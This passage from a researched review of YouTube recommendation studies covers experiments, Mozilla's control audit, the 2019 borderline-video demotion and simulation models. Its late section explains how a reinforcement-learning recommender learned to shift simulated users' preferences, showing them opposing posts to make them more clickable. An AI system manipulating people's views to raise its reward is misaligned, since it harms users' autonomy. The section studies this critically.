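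Liu, Hu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change people's beliefs, which experiments with bots can't show because bots have no opinions. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), they studied American volunteers on a website they had built to look like YouTube. It used real YouTube videos and recommendations, which the researchers could alter.

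In the main design, participants answered questions about their political views. About a week later they watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four suggestions, watching up to five in total. They could skip the rest of a video after 30 seconds. After the last video, they answered the questions again.

The researchers randomly varied the four suggestions that people saw after each video. In the balanced version, two suggestions took the same side as the video and two took the other side. In the slanted version, three took the same side. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

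| Study | Subject | Started | People recruited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gun control | June 2021 | 2,583 |
| 2 | Minimum wage | April 2022 | 2,442 |
| 3 | Minimum wage | April 2022 | 2,826 |
| 4 | Minimum wage | May 2024 | 1,032 |

On average, the slanted suggestions raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered it among those conservatives watched by 12 points. Much of this shift came from which videos were on the list, since someone choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points. People also showed some preference of their own, choosing videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict.

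Slanted suggestions had mixed effects on watch time. In Study 3, moderates who had started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer with slanted suggestions than with balanced ones. In Study 1, moderates who had started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner with slanted suggestions. Both differences are large, since the average visit lasted 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the "moderates" were in fact somewhat liberal and disliked being shown a run of conservative videos. If so, a recommender that maximized watch time would give one-sided suggestions only to people who liked that side.

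The effects on opinions were much smaller. The researchers measured attitudes on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In most comparisons, slanted suggestions made no detectable difference. Both exceptions were in Study 3, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. A shift of 0.05 equals one person in five moving one step along a five-point scale on every question. Study 2 asked about the same subject and found neither effect, so these results may not be reliable.

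The opening video had a clearer effect. Moderates who started with a conservative video and then got slanted suggestions ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, which shows that the questions could detect persuasion.

Study 4 tested the rabbit-hole idea more directly by removing the choice of videos. Participants watched a fixed series that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Almost 90% said they had learned something, but the two kinds of series had the same effect on opinions. The researchers had to build the escalating series because the real recommendations they collected from YouTube didn't escalate; those that followed extreme videos were slightly milder.

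The main weakness is how little people watched. Liu and colleagues point out that comparable experiments typically show people less than two minutes of material, and that many still find effects. But these participants watched at most five videos, while Caleb Cain's history contained more than 12,000. The researchers say they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or on a small group of especially susceptible people. If one person in 1,000 were susceptible, the 6,044 participants analysed in the first three studies would have included only about six such people.

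The videos also covered fairly ordinary topics. The researchers avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons, so the study can't show how people respond to the videos that worried Tufekci most. Someone who has heard arguments about gun control for 20 years may be harder to persuade than someone hearing a conspiracy theory for the first time. The study therefore gives good evidence that one-sided recommendations don't quickly polarize most people on familiar issues, but much weaker evidence about radicalization.

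### Nudging the recommender towards news

*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports a month-long experiment on YouTube itself, using people's own viewing. The researchers couldn't alter the recommender, so they changed the information it had about each viewer.

YouGov recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users, who installed a browser extension that recorded what YouTube recommended and what they watched. For the first week, the extension did nothing else. For the next two weeks, it also played news videos for one group in a hidden browser tab, so that YouTube would add the videos to their history. The videos came from 39 outlets that an independent ratings company had judged reliable and politically balanced. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news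 section. A third group saw no change. The extension kept recording afterwards so that the researchers could check whether any effects lasted.

The researchers had first used 8,600 simulated accounts, which replayed the histories of 215 real people, to work out how many news videos to play and how often.

The banner made no detectable difference to what people watched, but the hidden videos did. According to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which uses the experiment as a benchmark, the hidden videos raised news's share of recommendations by about 12 percentage points and its share of the videos people watched by about 16. People watched about one extra news video on each day they used YouTube.

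Yu and colleagues also found that the recommendations became less one-sided, especially for conservatives, and that the change lasted after the extension stopped playing the videos. People didn't spend less time on YouTube. Recommendations also had a stronger effect on later viewing than viewing had on later recommendations.

The news experiment is strong evidence that recommendations change what people watch. The participants hadn't asked for more news, and a direct appeal to watch it had failed, but they watched more once YouTube recommended it. This result and Hosseinmardi et al.'s conclusion that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences can both be right. In the bot experiment, recommendations were milder than what far-right viewers chose. The news experiment found that people choose differently when their recommendations change. YouTube's recommender could therefore strongly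 influence viewers and still, on average, moderate their viewing.

In principle, the same mechanism could work for extreme videos. If Daniel's flatmate watched a dozen conspiracy videos on his account, YouTube might start recommending similar ones to Daniel, and he might watch some. But people may accept news from a familiar broadcaster more readily than a conspiracy video from a stranger, so the size of the effect for news isn't a reliable estimate for extreme videos.

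Watching more news had no detectable effect on political participation, on how accurately people judged true and false claims, on polarization or on support for democratic norms. The experiment is a weak test of whether YouTube radicalizes people, since two weeks of balanced news shouldn't radicalize anyone. But the result fits the wider research. A 2026 review, *Consensus or conflict?*, found more evidence that recommenders affect the conditions linked to polarization, such as the range of views people see, than that they change people's opinions.

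### Telling YouTube to stop

Viewers can also try to change their recommendations with YouTube's controls. After collecting reports of videos people regretted watching, Mozilla tested those controls in a randomized experiment and published the results in 2022 as *Meager and inadequate*. On the study's main page, *Does this button work?*, Mozilla calls it the largest experimental audit of YouTube by independent researchers.

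Volunteers installed a new version of Mozilla's browser extension, which added a "Stop Recommending" button to each video. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four messages, depending on the group, or nothing in the control group. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 22,722 people took part between December 2021 and June 2022, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video.

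Mozilla then looked at what YouTube recommended next. Research assistants compared more than 40,000 pairs of videos, each made up of a video someone had rejected and a later recommendation to the same person. If the two were too similar, they counted the recommendation as bad. Tubefilter reported the share of bad recommendations in each group, and Gizmodo reported how many each control had prevented:

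| Message sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations | Reduction compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

Mozilla's software estimated that about 2.3% of all the control group's recommendations were unwanted. The 39% is much higher because Mozilla mostly gave its assistants pairs that the software had picked to cover the full range from unlikely to very likely to be unwanted. If "Don't recommend channel" reduced the 2.3% rate by the same proportion, it would fall to about 1.3%.

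"Don't recommend channel" works best when used literally, to reduce recommendations from one channel. In the control group, 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with 0.1% among people whose button sent "Don't recommend channel". Some of those people may have gone back to the channel through search, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every remaining recommendation. The controls also had more effect on the home page than beside a playing video, probably because Up Next depends so much on what is playing.

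YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism, because a person who rejects one video about the war in Ukraine may still want news about the war, and Mozilla would count a later video as bad if it was similar enough to the rejected one. It is less convincing when someone blocks a channel and still gets its videos, and it doesn't explain why clicking "Not interested" makes so little difference.

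Mozilla's test provides little evidence about extremism, because volunteers could reject anything from horror clips to Fox News segments. But it shows that YouTube's recommendations only partly follow what viewers say they want. A viewer who tries a Holocaust-denial video, dislikes it and clicks "Not interested" may well see something similar again.

### Why outsiders can't test the objective

None of these experiments changed what YouTube trains its recommender to maximize, so none tests the claim that watch time is to blame for rabbit holes. Outsiders can change a viewer's history, tell people or bots what to click, or build a copy of the site with different suggestions. They can't change the recommender's objective, because YouTube trains and runs it on its own servers. A browser extension can hide or rearrange the videos YouTube sends, but it can't find the videos that a recommender with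 another objective would have picked out of millions.

*Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* shows only that YouTube uses viewing time as a sign of interest. A recommender that maximized star ratings might do the same, because people tend to watch more of what they like. Changing how long an account watches therefore doesn't isolate the effect of maximizing watch time.

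Researchers can vary a recommender's objective on their own video site. Kim and Lee (2026), in *WatchLens*, describe a platform for doing this with real viewers. In their demonstration, they kept the videos and layout constant and changed only the recommendations beside the playing video. Such a site could compare a watch-time recommender with one that maximizes satisfaction, but it would have far fewer videos and viewers than YouTube and none of YouTube's years of data about them.

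Companies can run these tests on their own services. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), researchers randomly assigned Netflix users to eight groups of about a million people each. For five weeks they showed each group more of one category of programme, such as films or series. YouTube's engineers already run live tests.

To test the claim about watch time, YouTube could randomly assign some viewers to a recommender that maximizes watch time and others to one that maximizes satisfaction. It would count how much extreme material each person watched and survey a sample of them before and after the experiment. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that one adult in 100,000 becomes a committed follower of an extremist channel in five months, and that maximizing watch time doubles the rate. YouTube would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance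 of detecting the difference. Academics could not run an experiment that large, but it would involve only a small share of YouTube's two billion daily viewers.

Even then, the two groups could affect each other. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) studied a short-video service that showed users a "sleep reminder" to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo's explanation is that users liked the kind of video the campaign promoted, and the recommender learned to show more of it. If YouTube trained both recommenders on everyone's viewing, what one group watched could change the other group's recommendations. To prevent this, YouTube would need to keep the two groups' training data separate.

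Creators are harder to separate into groups than viewers are. If Munger is right that creators make angrier videos when such videos perform better, those videos would be available to both groups of viewers, and comparing the groups would miss that part of the effect. YouTube could instead try different recommendation objectives in different countries, but it would have only a few dozen countries to compare, each with its own politics.

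A new test would also provide little evidence about what the recommender did between 2012 and 2018, when the videos and the audience were different. The best remaining evidence about those years may be the results of YouTube's old live tests, if the company kept them. YouTube could reanalyze them to see how much each version of the recommender led people to watch extreme channels.

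## The 2019 limits on recommending borderline videos

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend borderline videos less often. Most of the audits described so far, and all of the experiments, took place after that date, so they tested a recommender that YouTube had already altered.

### What YouTube announced

The limits covered borderline videos and others that "could misinform users in harmful ways". YouTube's examples were videos that promote a fake miracle cure for a serious illness, claim that the Earth is flat, or make blatantly false claims about events such as the September 11 attacks. These videos would stay online, where people could still find them by searching, and YouTube might still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. The change began with a very small set of videos in the United States. YouTube expected it to affect less than 1% of the site's content,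 but that could still be a lot of videos, since YouTube was recommending more than 200 million a day on home pages alone.

In YouTube's 2021 account of its recommendation system, Goodrow wrote that the company began keeping racy and violent videos out of recommendations in 2011 and demoting tabloid-style ones in 2015. The 2019 policy was harder to apply because YouTube now had to judge whether a video's claims were true.

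Clive Thompson's Wired article *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories* traces the idea for the limits to the October 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, when people uploaded videos claiming the attack was staged and YouTube recommended some of them. Executives decided in early 2018 to act on such videos even when they broke no rule. They announced the policy about a year later, one day after BuzzFeed published an investigation of the recommendations, as Kelleher (2019) noted in *Up Next*.

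### How the demotion works

People can't check every upload, so YouTube has them rate a sample and trains software to imitate their judgments. The engineers showed Thompson about three dozen questions that raters answer. For example, raters say whether a video is "inaccurate, misleading, or deceptive", and then tick boxes for the kind of falsehood, such as an urban legend or an unsubstantiated conspiracy theory. They also say whether the video is intolerant of a group and, if so, whether it is satire. Goodrow told Thompson that people agree more on specific questions like these than on whether something is "harmful misinformation".

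Up to nine people rate each video, and doctors rate the medical ones. When raters are too divided, YouTube doesn't treat the video as borderline. Woojin Kim, a YouTube vice-president, said this often happens with contentious political topics. The process therefore works better on claims that almost everyone rejects, like a flat Earth, than on the partisan videos at the centre of the rabbit-hole thesis.

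YouTube's engineers used tens of thousands of rated videos to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. It relies mainly on a video's title, description, comments and transcript, because the footage often shows only a person talking. It also uses data on what people watch before and after the video. A National Geographic film called "Round Earth vs. Flat Earth" might share most of its words with a conspiracy video, but its viewers probably go on to watch a scientist's lecture rather than a video claiming the CIA is hiding UFOs.

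The classifier scores each video for how likely it is to be borderline, and the recommender weighs that score with other signals, including predicted satisfaction. YouTube hasn't published how much weight the score gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flat-earth video earns 12 points for a committed flat-earther and 5 for Daniel, who likes astronomy, and the best alternative earns 4 for each. If YouTube halves the flat-earth video's points, the video still ranks first for the flat-earther, with 6, but drops below the alternative for Daniel, with 2.5. A moderate penalty would change recommendations more for people with a passing interest than for people already committed.

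Mark Sargent, who makes flat-earth videos, described a heavier penalty. His videos began drawing very few new viewers in January 2019, and he told Thompson that YouTube would now "basically" never recommend flat-earth videos. Raters also judge how authoritative a video is, and YouTube promotes videos that score high when people watch news and information. Sargent's viewers began to see more from CBS, ABC and Jimmy Kimmel, some of it mocking conspiracy theories.

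### What YouTube says the policy achieved

YouTube has published several figures since January 2019, and they count different things:

| Date | Figure | What YouTube counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Less than 1% | Share of content on YouTube that the change would affect |
| June 2019 | Fall of over 50% | US watch time of these videos from recommendations |
| December 2019 | Average fall of 70% | US watch time of these videos from recommendations to people who didn't subscribe to the channel |
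| December 2019 | "A fraction of 1%" | Borderline videos' share of everything watched in the US |
| September 2021 | Goal of below 0.5% | Views of borderline videos from recommendations, as a share of all views |

The June figure exists in two versions. In the copy of *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* now on YouTube's blog, the company wrote that watch time had fallen by over 50%. In the 2019 copy on Google's Indian blog, it wrote that the number of views had fallen by that much, and Nieman Lab quoted the same wording. If people gave up brief visits but kept watching long videos, views could halve while watch time barely changed.

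A footnote to *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explains that the 70% figure compares average watch time in the 28 days to 14 October 2019 with the level when YouTube began acting in January. But the figure leaves out viewing by a channel's subscribers. If Daniel watched ten hours of an alien-conspiracy channel through recommendations in January, then subscribed in March and kept watching ten hours a month, his contribution to the figure would fall from ten hours to zero.

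YouTube hasn't said how many hours it started from or which videos it counted, so outsiders can't tell whether the January and October figures cover the same videos. It may have followed one fixed list of videos, which people would probably have watched less over time anyway, or it may have counted whatever the classifier flagged each month. The company launched more than 30 changes to the system that year, and said in June that it would be able to cover "even more borderline videos".

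Half a percent of YouTube's daily viewing would be about five million hours, although YouTube set its goal in views, not hours. The December 2019 share covers all viewing in one country, while the 2021 goal counts only views from recommendations, as a share of all views on the site. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether YouTube made progress.

Thompson pointed out that nobody could confirm YouTube's claims because the company won't release its internal data. Mozilla collected YouTube's responses to critical news stories and filed one from February 2021 under the heading "We already 'fixed' this. Also, trust us".

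### Counting conspiracy recommendations from outside

Faddoul and colleagues started collecting recommendations in October 2018, three months before the announcement, which let them compare the periods before and after it. Every day until February 2020, their program opened the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels, without an account or cookies, and recorded the first 20 suggestions. The researchers kept the day's 1,000 most recommended videos and used their own classifier to look for conspiracy theories in the comments, titles, descriptions and transcripts. About 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it caught about 86% of the conspiratorial videos. To allow for mistakes, they counted a video the classifier scored at 0.75 as three-quarters of a conspiracy recommendation.

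Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of recommendations at their peak, around the end of 2018. The share fell steadily from April 2019 to a low of 3% at the beginning of June, when YouTube announced its 50% reduction, and then partly recovered.

The researchers calculated a second share, weighting each suggestion in proportion to the views of the video it appeared beside, because more people could have seen suggestions beside popular videos. This share peaked at about 6%. It was lowest in May 2019 and then climbed steadily. By early 2020, it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the policy.

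YouTube's 70% and the researchers' 40% can both be right, because they measure different things. YouTube measured watch time among all its American viewers. Faddoul's team measured suggestions to an anonymous browser and looked only for conspiracy theories, which are one part of what YouTube calls borderline. Starting from January 2019 also makes YouTube's reduction look larger. The researchers' data show that conspiracy recommendations had just been through what they call a boom, so some of the fall might have happened without any new policy.

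The changes affected channels unevenly. Ten channels, including that of David Icke, who claims that reptiles secretly rule the world, supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. Five others, among them Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and his colleagues think YouTube was mostly selecting by channel, and that large channels that mix ordinary videos with conspiratorial ones benefited.

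Classifier errors may explain some of this rebound. In a later study that reused the data, another team found 28 of the flagged videos on mainstream news channels. Most were about UFOs, and many, such as "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens", were probably not conspiratorial. One of the five rising channels, The Nimitz Encounters, shares its name with a well-known Navy UFO sighting. If YouTube replaced Icke with reports about Navy pilots, the classifier may have counted some of the improvement as a rebound.

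The researchers suggest other reasons for the rebound. Video makers may have learned to get around the system, YouTube may have shifted work from people to software, or it may have changed its mind and loosened its standards because viewers were unhappy or watching less.

YouTube had nearly eliminated suggestions for flat-earth and September 11 conspiracies, and the team found none about the new coronavirus. But it still recommended videos claiming that aliens built the pyramids or that climate change is a hoax. Hany Farid, one of the researchers, took this to mean that YouTube could remove any topic it chose. "They use the word 'can't' when they mean 'won't,'" he told the New York Times. Another possible explanation for the climate videos is that they split YouTube's raters in a way that flat-earth videos don't.

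YouTube objected that most people use the site while logged in, and that the researchers' choice of channels was subjective. Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised Ledwich and Zaitsev for using logged-out data, thought such data could fairly show a trend over time, but not the effect on users. Logged-out data omits the viewers whom a moderate penalty would affect least. Chen and colleagues' 2020 viewing records show that YouTube still often suggested extremist channels beside extremist videos.

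### Sharing on Twitter and Reddit

Demoted videos can still spread through links on other sites. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) compared how often people shared such videos on Twitter and Reddit in the four months before and after the announcement. They used the 6,752 conspiracy videos from Faddoul's study, about 86,000 videos from 80 channels that specialized in conspiracy videos, and about 41,000 from the "Alternative Influence Network", a set of political channels that researchers regard as a route to radicalization. They used mainstream news videos as a comparison.

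They had reason to think YouTube had demoted the political channels too. They cite a report by Nicolas Suzor of Queensland University of Technology, who found that the network's share of recommendations fell from 7.8% in the first two weeks of February 2019 to 0.4% in the two weeks after 15 February.

The researchers fitted this equation to each group of videos on each site:

ln(Gₜ + 1) = β₁ ln(Vₜ + 1) + β₂ ln(Gₜ₋₁ + 1) + β₃T + β₄d

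Gₜ is the number of links to the group's videos on day t, Vₜ is the number of links to any YouTube video, and Gₜ₋₁ is the group's count the day before. T is 0 before the announcement and 1 after it, so β₃ measures a sudden change. The variable d is the number of days since the announcement, so β₄ measures a gradual change. The "+ 1" avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Because YouTube had promised to introduce the policy gradually, the researchers expected a negative β₄.

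They found one for the conspiracy videos on both sites. Sharing fell by about 0.7% a day, a rate that would more than halve it in four months. Sharing of the political network's videos fell by about 0.3% a day. But on Reddit, sharing of videos from the conspiracy-focused channels jumped by about 16%. The averages show the same contrast:

| Change in share of YouTube links after 25 January 2019 | Twitter | Reddit |
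|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos | −21% | −41% |
| Videos from conspiracy-focused channels | +29% | +5% |
| Alternative Influence Network | −5% | −19% |
| Mainstream news | +46% | +19% |

On 1 February YouTube removed a feature that automatically tweeted creators' new videos, which may have distorted the Twitter averages but not the Reddit ones. The proportion of tweets with a YouTube link was about a third lower after the announcement than before. If most of the lost tweets came from ordinary creators, every other group's share would have risen without anyone sharing more of its videos. This could account for most of the rise in mainstream news on Twitter.

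The timing complicates the claim that demotion reduced sharing of the political videos. Suzor dated the fall in recommendations to mid-February, but sharing didn't clearly drop until mid-May. The claim fits the conspiracy videos better, since both recommendations and sharing fell in April. But the list contains videos that YouTube had recommended heavily, many of them probably during the boom, and interest in them may simply have faded. Buntain and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect, and note that they counted shares, not views.

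They offer two explanations for the rise in videos from conspiracy-focused channels. The channels may have switched to milder videos to stay within the policy, or YouTube may have replaced the borderline videos with the most similar ones it was still willing to recommend, which would often come from the same channels. The second explanation resembles what Faddoul's team saw when conspiracy recommendations moved from Icke to larger, more mixed channels.

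### Removing videos and demoting them

In June 2019, while the demotion was still limited to the United States, YouTube separately banned videos claiming that one group is superior in order to justify discrimination, including those that glorify Nazi ideology. It also banned videos denying that well-documented violent events, such as the Holocaust and the Sandy Hook shooting, happened.

Removal takes a video away from everyone, including subscribers and people who follow a link, while demotion affects only whether YouTube suggests it. The Holocaust-denial video in Tufekci's column would have been a candidate for demotion in May 2019 and for removal in July. Creators can see when YouTube removes a video, but Buntain and colleagues point out that creators can't tell when it demotes one, and so can't contest the decision. Goodrow says YouTube doesn't remove borderline videos because misinformation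 changes quickly and often lacks the clear consensus that exists about terrorism or child safety.

The effects of the two policies overlap in YouTube's results. YouTube wrote in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 1* (2019) that enforcement of a new rule can take months to build up, so it was removing more supremacist videos during the months it measured for the 70% claim. If YouTube had counted any of those videos as borderline in January, removing them would make demotion look more effective.

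In 2017 YouTube stopped people from commenting on or sharing certain supremacist videos and limited its recommendations of them. It says their views fell by 80% on average. Munger and Phillips found that alt-right viewing fell well before the 2019 policy, and the 2017 limits could explain part of that fall.

Removing a video can also backfire. In May 2020 YouTube took down *Plandemic*, a popular video full of false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines. Buntain and colleagues show that people reposted it on YouTube for the rest of the month and shared copies on BitChute, a site with looser rules. They suggest demotion might have avoided this, though a single case isn't enough to confirm it.

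Demoting a video doesn't stop people from reaching it through links. Goodrow wrote that by 2021 borderline videos got most of their views from sources other than recommendations to non-subscribers. In February 2022 Mohan discussed ways to slow their spread on other sites, including disabling links and embedded players or showing a warning first. He had more reservations about disabling links than about warnings, according to Tubefilter (2022).

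YouTube has since become more lenient about removal. News organisations reported in 2025 that it had told moderators to leave up some rule-breaking videos if they were in the public interest. It also said it would let some banned creators return, including people whose channels it had terminated under COVID-19 and election rules it had since dropped. In May 2025, YouTube still stated on its page about harmful content that its policy included reducing the spread of borderline videos.

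When YouTube removes fewer videos, more are left for it to demote. Looser rules may also change which videos it demotes, because the company defines borderline videos by how close they come to breaking its rules. When YouTube drops a rule against false claims about vaccines, a video that used to fall just short of breaking it may no longer count as borderline. YouTube's figure for borderline viewing could then fall even if people watched just as many videos making false claims. The company doesn't seem to have published a new figure since the 2025 changes.

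### Does a fix imply an earlier fault?

Chen and colleagues found few rabbit holes in 2020, and some commentators credited the 2019 policy. Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023) treated the findings as a sign that YouTube's efforts had worked, and raised the question of how influential the site had been before them. In Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Julie Millican of Media Matters, which monitors right-wing misinformation, also credited YouTube with improving. Both reactions suggest that the problem used to be worse, but Chen's team had no records from before the change, so their study can't show a decline.

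YouTube's own 70% figure is better evidence of a fall, but it doesn't establish that the recommendations had been doing harm either. If YouTube stopped recommending jazz, people would spend far less time on recommended jazz, but that wouldn't mean YouTube had been forcing jazz on them. The fall shows that recommendations used to lead to a good deal of borderline viewing, but not whether viewers had wanted the videos, whether the videos became steadily more extreme, or whether they changed anyone's mind. Some viewers may also have found the same videos by searching, and YouTube hasn't said how much total viewing of them fell.

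The policy undermines one of YouTube's defences. Mohan and company spokespeople had said that extreme videos don't perform well. If that had been true for every viewer, a recommender that accurately predicted viewers' behaviour would rarely have suggested such videos, and YouTube would have had little to cut. It needed a special penalty because its ordinary ranking was still recommending them to some people.

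By 2019 YouTube was already using satisfaction as well as engagement to rank videos, and it still needed the penalty on borderline ones. The penalty therefore doesn't mean that watch time was to blame.

People who reject the rabbit-hole thesis sometimes mistakenly treat low figures from after 2019 as proof that nothing was wrong in 2016. Tech Policy Press' *Perhaps YouTube fixed its algorithm. It did not fix its extremism problem* objects to the focus on the algorithm itself, comparing it to a restaurant blaming bad food on the recipe without saying who chose the recipe.

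YouTube began limiting recommendations of borderline videos in the United States in January 2019 and in Britain, Ireland and South Africa later, so for a while viewers in similar countries had different recommenders. Comparing those countries could partly show how the limits affected total viewing of these videos, however people reached them. If total viewing fell in the United States but not in Britain, that would be good evidence that recommendations had been creating some of it. If it stayed level in both, people probably found the videos another way. YouTube has the records to make this comparison, but the only reduction it has published is for recommended viewing in the United States.

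## Simulations, and why the studies disagree

Nobody outside YouTube can rerun the years when its recommender supposedly radicalized people, so some researchers have built simulations in which simulated viewers choose from simulated videos. These show what would happen if viewers and recommenders followed certain rules, but they can't show what YouTube did. One such model may explain why audits and viewing records seem to contradict each other.

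### Interests that feed on themselves

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, modelled a loop in which the recommender shows a person something, her reaction changes how much it interests her, and the recommender adjusts to her reaction. They call her interests "degenerate" if they drift without limit from where they started.

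Their simulated user had an interest score for each of 100 items, which could stand for single videos or whole categories. A score of 0 meant a 50% chance of clicking on the item, and a score of 2 meant about 88%. For about half the items, each click raised the score slightly and each refusal lowered it. A user with a score of 2 clicks on such an item far more often than she refuses it, so her score tends to rise each time she sees it, making her even more likely to click the next time. For the other items, each click lowered the score and each refusal raised it, as with a joke that gets less funny each time.

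The researchers compared five recommenders, each of which showed the user five items at a time for 5,000 rounds. The one that picked items at random changed her interests most slowly. One that was given her exact interests and always showed her favourites changed them much faster. The fastest was given how quickly each interest would grow and always showed the items in which her interest would grow fastest, which would also get the most clicks in the long run. Two standard learning algorithms, which had to learn her tastes by trial and error, changed her interests faster than the random recommender but more slowly than the other two.

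When the researchers added a little randomness to the recommender that showed favourites, the drift sped up, because the randomness led it to items whose appeal grew faster. Only larger amounts slowed the drift. A growing supply of new items stopped it for the random recommender and both learning algorithms, though the last of these needed a faster supply. YouTube gets new videos constantly, but this helps less if the items in the simulation stand for topics, because someone can watch a different flat-earth video every day.

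A person who ends up watching only cello lessons would count as "degenerate", so the term doesn't imply political extremism. The model assumes that interests grow with clicks, though Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the real pattern is usually unknown. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that the model treats users and items as independent of one another, which conflicts with collaborative filtering. YouTube uses this method, which recommends what similar people have watched.

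### Could a recommender learn to change people?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a stronger argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Software that maximizes clicks can learn what people already like, or it can change people so that they are easier to please. Russell argues that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the software gets more clicks by making people more extreme, even if no engineer intends it. Tufekci's restaurant also changes its customers' tastes, but only as a by-product of serving what sells, whereas the software Russell describes changes people because doing so increases clicks.

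For this to happen, the software must be trained to count later clicks. A recommender trained only on the next click won't learn to give up one click today for three next week, though it may still change tastes by accident, as DeepMind's favourites-only recommender did. The recommendations must also change people strongly enough for the software to learn the effect from noisy data. Finally, extreme people must click more, since making people predictable doesn't help if they predictably click on nothing. Russell presents the process as having already happened, which needs much more evidence than the claim that it could.

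Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether software can learn such a strategy. They say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. This distinguishes tampering from serving existing preferences, which may be all a recommender is doing when it shows a conspiracy theorist more conspiracy videos.

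Their program used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much total reward each choice will eventually bring. It made 30 recommendations to one of five simulated people, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. The "strong left" person initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The researchers also added a rule based on studies of real social media users. Whenever a left-wing person saw a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts rose, up to 75%. The same rule applied in reverse to right-wing people.

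The program learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session estimating what a left-wing person liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed him right-wing posts, although he rarely clicked on them. It then switched to left-wing posts, which he was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing people. The rule didn't affect centrists, who mostly got what they already liked.

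Whether this gains clicks overall depends on how strongly people react. Showing the strong-left person one right-wing post at the start loses the program 0.3 of a click on average, because he clicks on 10% of those instead of 40%. Suppose it raises his chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth, from 40% to 44%. Over the other 29 recommendations, the program would gain about 1.2 clicks. If the chance rose by only a hundredth, to 40.4%, the gain would be about 0.1 of a click, and the program would get more clicks by not influencing his opinions.

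The simulation therefore shows that a program can find and use a way of polarizing people when researchers supply one. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the simulation is highly abstract and less useful for understanding how tampering would appear in practice. They worried that the program chose a polarizing strategy even though a much simpler one earned similar rewards. But the simpler strategy picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations, so it would also have polarized people a little by chance.

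The reinforcement-learning system that YouTube's engineers described in 2018 optimized over a horizon of only 4 to 10 hours. In Liu's experiments, a handful of one-sided videos barely moved people's opinions, so trying to change them would do little to increase such a system's reward. The learned strategy would also differ from the pattern Tufekci described, because a left-wing viewer would see a burst of right-wing videos and then a long run of left-wing ones. The audits described earlier reported no such burst, although they didn't test for one.

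### The amplification paradox

Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the 2019 audit that tracked commenters, later tried to explain a puzzle in the research. Several audits had found that following YouTube's recommendations leads to more extreme videos, while viewing records suggested that people mostly reach such videos in other ways. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, built a model in which both findings are true:

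1. They created 600 users, ordered from the most left-wing to the most right-wing, and 600 videos. The videos comprised 200 from the centre, 125 each from the left and right, and 75 each from the far left and far right. The more extreme a topic, the fewer users it strongly appealed to.
2. The recommender offered a user 20 videos at a time, scoring each by how many of the ten users with the most similar histories had watched it. It had no information about politics.
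3. Every user chose videos by preference, about 60 times on average, which gave the recommender a set of viewing records.
4. The researchers then picked users at random, replaced each one's history with a single video, and recorded what the recommender offered next.

In the first simulation, these users picked at random from the recommendations, as many audit programs do. Wherever they started, the share of far-left and far-right videos rose. For users who began with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% at the first step to about 17% at the twentieth.

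In the second simulation, users were more likely to pick the videos they valued more. Those who began with a centrist video rarely saw or chose extreme ones. No group watched more far-left or far-right material than it would have if its members had chosen by preference from the whole catalogue, with no recommender, and on average users watched less of it.

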